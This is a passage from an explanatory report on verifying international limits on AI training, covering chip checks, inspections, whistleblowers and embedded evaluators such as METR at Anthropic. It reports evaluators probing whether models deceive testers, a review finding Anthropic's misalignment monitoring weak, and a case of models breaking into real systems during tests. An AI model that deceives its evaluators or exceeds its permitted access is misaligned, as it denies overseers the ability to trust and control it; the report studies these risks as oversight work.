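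Someone could defeat this check by copying a chip's secret key, so that another device could answer in its place, or by taking over one of the servers. China would also have little reason to trust a system run by Nvidia. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible back doors in its H20 chips, after American politicians had called for chips to be tracked.

### Inspecting on site

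Physical inspections could begin as soon as governments allow them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use, though they need a lot of staff and cannot monitor continuously.

An inspector can look for missing chips by checking a random sample. If a company has secretly moved 10% of its chips elsewhere, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a version without a visit, in which the owner must deliver particular chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A neutral office would be more acceptable in an agreement between rivals.

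Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by switching machines on and checking the identities of the people showing them round.

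Live video is cheaper, but a cheat could replace the footage with AI-generated video. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack.

Inspectors must also be able to visit sites that a country has not declared. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, concentrated on declared sites in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme.

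### Checking what the chips did

A company could also hide a forbidden run in a data centre that inspectors already know about. Suppose the site has 500,000 H100s, which provide about 4.4 billion chip-hours a year. The example run needs about 700 million, or 16% of the total. The owner would have to account for more than 84% of the site's computing time that year to show that no such run had taken place.

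Inspectors could test the owner's account by repeating randomly chosen parts of the declared work and comparing the results. They would have to do this in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the company's code, and no such data centre exists. A cheat might also write code that gave convincing results when inspectors reran it. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code as an unsolved problem.

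Engineers have proposed several other methods, each with a different weakness:

- Security features in the chips could record what they do, but a rival might not trust the company that designed them.
- Devices on the cables between chips could record their traffic, but the strongest versions require new hardware.
- Power meters could show how hard the chips are working, but not reliably what they are working on.
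- A mathematical proof could show that a computation took place as described without revealing the data, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies its cost as the main obstacle.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The recordings would provide evidence for later checks, but they could not reveal an undeclared data centre.

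Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the verification methods they studied need years of research. One of the quicker options is a secure processor that inspectors could add to existing chips. Engineers could probably design and test it in under two years. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, governments could compensate by giving inspectors more physical access, but that is what rivals are least willing to allow.

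### Relying on people

Whistleblowers could expose a violation without any new technology. A large secret project needs engineers, builders and managers, and any of them might report it. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 18% for 20 people. The real chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

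California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but no international programme protects someone who reports a violation by their own government. Such a programme would need a secure way to receive reports and probably a safe place for the whistleblower to live. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. Both methods would probably work less well in China, where an employee would risk much more by speaking to foreigners.

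Governments could also use their spies, as they do to check other agreements. Spying does not require the other country's permission, but the evidence it produces is hard to share. If Washington accused Beijing of a secret training run based on an agent's report, it could not prove the charge to other governments without endangering that agent.

### How a forbidden run could get smaller

The limit in an agreement largely determines how hard it is to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Using the H100 figures above, a 100-day run at each level would need:

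| Operations | Where the figure appears | Chips | Power | Could satellites find a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Two of the proposals | 290,000 | 400 MW | Very probably |
| 10^26 | California's law | 29,000 | 40 MW | Probably, unless someone hides it |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act and one proposal | 2,900 | 4 MW | Unreliably |
| 10^24 | One proposal | 290 | 0.4 MW | Almost certainly not |

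A cheater could also split a large run among many small sites. The example run would fit into 58 data centres with 5,000 chips each, each drawing about 7 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to detect the sites reliably. The sites would have to exchange large amounts of data, which would slow the training and create traffic that investigators might notice. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections of monitored chips so that the chips could send answers to users but not the much larger updates that training requires.

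Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after four years a model that once took 10^27 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which would require 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would have many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

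An agreement could also restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors could enforce such a restriction only on chips they already monitor. A small secret laboratory could still discover a better algorithm and use it on its own machines.

Distillation is another way around the limit. If training the student model took a thousandth of the operations, 290 chips would be enough. A limit on training is therefore better at controlling who can advance the frontier than who can follow, and each new frontier model gives followers a better model to distill.

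### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could investigate whether a model deceives its testers and whether a company follows its own safety rules, which counting chips cannot show. Amodei called them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had already tried a more limited form of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risks from AI agents the companies used internally.

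On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. They have desks, company laptops and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can remove information in a few agreed categories. METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

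Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, of which only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). That month it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

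Another concern is evaluators' financial ties to AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays it directly for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Non-profit evaluators would use their own funds, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

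Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

### What outsiders have established

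METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are the best evidence so far of what outside examination can achieve. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of its training or safeguards.

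They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based these conclusions on the internal report alone, under an older arrangement that let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic did not block publication or remove anything.

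A review like this can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but the reviewers depended on Anthropic's description of its own models. A foreign government would learn that independent experts thought the risk was low in July but had little confidence in the methods behind that judgement.

In November METR published a study based on much wider access, including internal data and staff interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

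Readers cannot fully check the finding about speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason, but it points to a difficulty for any agreement on pace, because the evidence that a company is keeping to a limit may also show its rivals how to speed up.

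Preparing records for outside reviewers can help a company find incidents it had overlooked. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. While collecting records to share with METR, an outside organization, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

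Even with better access, the tests themselves would be limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from a test beyond its specific settings.

### Would rivals admit each other's evaluators?

Neither China nor the United States has publicly offered to let the other's evaluators work inside its companies, and both have strong reasons to refuse. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn how to train a better model without taking any files. Amodei believes Anthropic is the only frontier company that bans even Chinese-controlled customers, according to a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Chinese companies would have similar fears about American evaluators, and their government would worry that the evaluators were looking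 for evidence of smuggled chips or distillation.

Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a rival's intelligence service would try harder.

Each country could instead use its own evaluators and let the other country review the evaluators' records, on terms like those of the 2022 audit agreement. The reviewers would also need proof that the evaluators had tested the model that customers use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a secure area of a chip that reveals only the result, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a government.

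Open-weight models make part of this checking easier. American evaluators can already download and test DeepSeek's published models without asking for permission. But they can learn little from published weights about a company's unreleased models or how it trains them.

The two governments could begin by testing the methods instead of inspecting each other's companies. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two treaties limiting underground tests, which had gone unratified since the 1970s, took effect in 1990.

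In an AI version, each side could run ordinary work on a few hundred older chips and hide a small training run in it for the other side's engineers to find. Neither would have to reveal a frontier model. Each might keep its best ways of hiding a run secret, but the exercise would still show which sensors and records both sides would accept as evidence.
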